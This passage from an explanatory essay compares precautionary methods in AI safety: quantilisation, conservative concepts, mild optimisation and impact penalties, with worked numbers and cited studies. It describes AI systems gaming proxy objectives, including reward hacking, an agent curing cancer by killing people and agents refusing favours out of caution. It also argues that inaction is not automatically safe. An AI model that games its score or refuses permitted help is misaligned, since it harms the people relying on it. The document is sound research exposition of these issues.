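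The bound holds whichever actions turn out to be harmful, so it doesn't require assuming that strange actions are bad. But ordinary behaviour gives no assurance that actions people hardly ever take are safe. An optimiser that made one of these actions more than 1/q times as likely as usual would break the bound if that action caused all the harm. The quantiliser makes the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/q times as likely as usual, which gives the best expected score possible within that limit.

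Treating the unknown this way also makes good surprises unlikely. If engineers would draw something like NASA's evolved antenna once in a million designs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000 tries, even though it worked much better than the conventional antenna. MIRI acknowledged that the method reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI.

The protection may also be too weak. If a cost of 1 stands for a disaster, the example allows a one in ten chance of disaster, compared with one in 1,000 for ordinary behaviour. The protection is weaker still if harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose three ingredients are harmless alone but poisonous together, and a cook would add each independently with a probability of one in 1,000, so the chance of all three is one in a billion. If a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes each choice separately, each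 ingredient can become 100 times as likely, so the chance of all three can rise a millionfold, to one in 1,000.

*Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and will almost certainly get a good one. But it asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and says that reducing q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

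### If surprises can be very good

The bound on cost is less reassuring if actions can also have hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true value as U plus a hidden effect, which may be good or bad. He assumes that the hidden effects of ordinary behaviour average at least −k and that no single one is better than c. A quantiliser then guarantees

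$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

The guarantee gets worse as c rises, so the possibility of very good surprises makes the quantiliser less safe. Suppose there are 100 equally common actions. One does hidden good worth 99 and the others each do hidden harm worth 1, so ordinary behaviour breaks even on average. If the beneficial action scores lowest on U, a quantiliser that drops only the bottom 1% will lose 1 every time. If both figures were a thousand times larger, it would lose 1,000 every time.

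A related post, *when to use quantilization*, compares quantilising, maximising and imitating. If hidden harms can be unlimited but hidden benefits can't, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If benefits can be unlimited but harms can't, the best choice is either to maximise or to imitate. If neither has a limit, which the post describes as likely for an AI acting freely in the world, only imitation gives any guarantee.

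Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

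### Keeping to familiar examples

Another approach is to give an AI a narrower idea of what it is supposed to produce. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of someone who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit the concept she has in mind, and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits her answers, but it also includes −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" fits them too and includes far fewer numbers. A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible.

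If an AI avoided novelty, its designers wouldn't have to think of everything that might go wrong. An AI that learns to make burritos from a few good ones might take "burrito" to include poisoned ones unless someone has shown it every kind of poison. A conservative AI would make a burrito very like the ones it had seen. It would also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients from a shop rather than building the burrito out of molecules.

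Such an AI would reject the antenna because it doesn't look like earlier antennas. Arbital suggests that the AI could ask a person to review an unusual step that seems much better than the alternatives. That would allow some good surprises, but only those the person can check.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that penalising unfamiliarity can work well. They had a small language model generate up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. They trained a second program to predict how the reward model represents typical answers. This program predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they used the size of its error as a penalty.

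| How the answer was chosen from 512 | School maths problems solved | Harder reasoning problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward after the penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On the harder problems, which were unlike those used to train the second program, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than using it. But all these problems have known right answers, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where the best option is something nobody would have expected. Yu and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier method for being so cautious that it rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual.

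### Stopping when the result is good enough

Mild optimisation limits how hard an AI tries. In the example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI that is asked to paint a car pink paints the car and stops. The AI needs a limit on effort as well as a threshold for success. If it were told only to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it could still choose one that uses a galaxy's worth of resources to reach 99.999999%. According to the article, mildness isn't sufficient on its own, because even an easy plan that does well enough on U may be low in V.

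A mild optimiser stops early, so it misses any better solutions that further optimisation would find. That might mean missing a slightly quicker win in chess, or a cure in medicine that nobody would find without an enormous search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the similar point that limiting how long an agent learns, or how far it can move from its original behaviour, reduces risk but also limits how much good the agent can do.

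Designers can't always tell when to stop optimising by watching the early results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how true reward changes as certain methods optimise a proxy harder. True reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a designer who stopped when true reward began to fall would miss the later gains.

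Choosing more randomly has a similar drawback. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a method of picking a chatbot's answers that was designed to protect privacy. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the method exploits them only up to a fixed limit, however many answers it considers. But the chance that its pick scores higher than an ordinary answer also levels off below 100%.

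### Penalties for side effects

An AI could also be cautious about how much it changes the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of "low impact" that would stop a powerful AI from making extensive changes, even if its goal was dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that the AI would avoid such changes because they were large, not because it judged them bad.

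A change can be unfamiliar without being large, and vice versa. The evolved antenna was strange, but it changed little outside the satellite, so an AI with a strict limit on its impact could have chosen it. The same limit would have ruled out eradicating smallpox because it changed so many lives, even though health workers did it largely with vaccines that doctors already knew well.

One way to measure impact is to see how an action affects the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. Alex Turner and colleagues devised this method, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

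$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \left|Q_i(a) - Q_i(a_0)\right|,$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious default such as doing nothing, $Q_i(a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that an improvement counts against an action as much as a loss of the same size. Suppose λ is 1, doing nothing scores 0, and a new vaccine scores 10 on U. If the vaccine makes two other goals easier to achieve by 8 and 5, its total is 10 − 13 = −3, so the agent does nothing. If the vaccine instead made both goals harder by the same amounts, its total would also be −3.

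Overman and Bayati replace the other goals with scores from several overseers. They raise λ after a bad result and lower it after a good one. This keeps the long-run rate of bad results close to a chosen target, which is useful if each bad result does limited damage but offers much less protection if the first one does permanent damage.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some idea of how much help is lost through caution. In its experiment, AI agents did one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for side effects reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of requests that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help them choose safer ways of granting favours without refusing as many. Where people can supply that kind of information, they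 may be able to reduce harm while giving up less help.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes how a penalty on impact might itself produce bad surprises. An AI that had to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate the same. The penalty is another objective that a strong optimiser could satisfy in a way nobody intended.

### Objections to precaution

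A familiar-looking plan can be harmful. Arbital notes that an AI with a conservative idea of how to make people smile might give them heroin, since people already take it. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, so an AI that imitated them would have bled patients too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a system can move only a short way from its original behaviour. Its true reward falls from 0.3085 to about 0.042, while its score ends at 0.870, because a short move is enough to reach outputs that the score badly overrates.

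Quantilisers don't solve this problem, because their bound on expected cost is the expected cost of ordinary behaviour divided by q. If that cost is 0.3 and q is 0.01, the bound is 30, which rules nothing out when the worst possible cost is 1.

Doing nothing also has downsides. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes avoiding all action as safe but useless in practice, but it isn't safe for a patient with a burst appendix. If refusing both gambles gave you −2 instead of 0, you should take the first gamble, because −1.1 is better than −2.

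Side-effect penalties can hide the harm of inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so doing nothing is never penalised. This sensibly avoids blaming an agent for changes it didn't cause. But treating a penalty of zero as proof that inaction is harmless builds status quo bias into the method.

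Precaution can also forbid every option. Almost anything an AI does will eventually change the weather, if only by moving some air. Arbital points out that if this counts as the greatest possible impact, every action gets the same penalty, and the AI behaves as if there were no penalty at all. Ignoring effects that nobody can foresee would avoid this problem, but it might let the AI release a poison as long as it didn't know who would drink it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing measures of impact are hard to apply when an agent can't observe everything that matters.

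The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to build a powerful AI. If Hanson is right about the pace of cultural change, the world without that AI will also become very unfamiliar within a few centuries. A rule against entering any future we can't evaluate would then forbid both building the AI and not building it. To choose, people would have to compare how bad the results of each could be, how likely the worst ones are and whether anyone could undo them. Extinction would be permanent, which favours delay if people can use the time to learn and still build the AI later. The case for delay is weaker if a disease that the AI could have cured kills millions of people in the meantime, since their deaths are permanent too.
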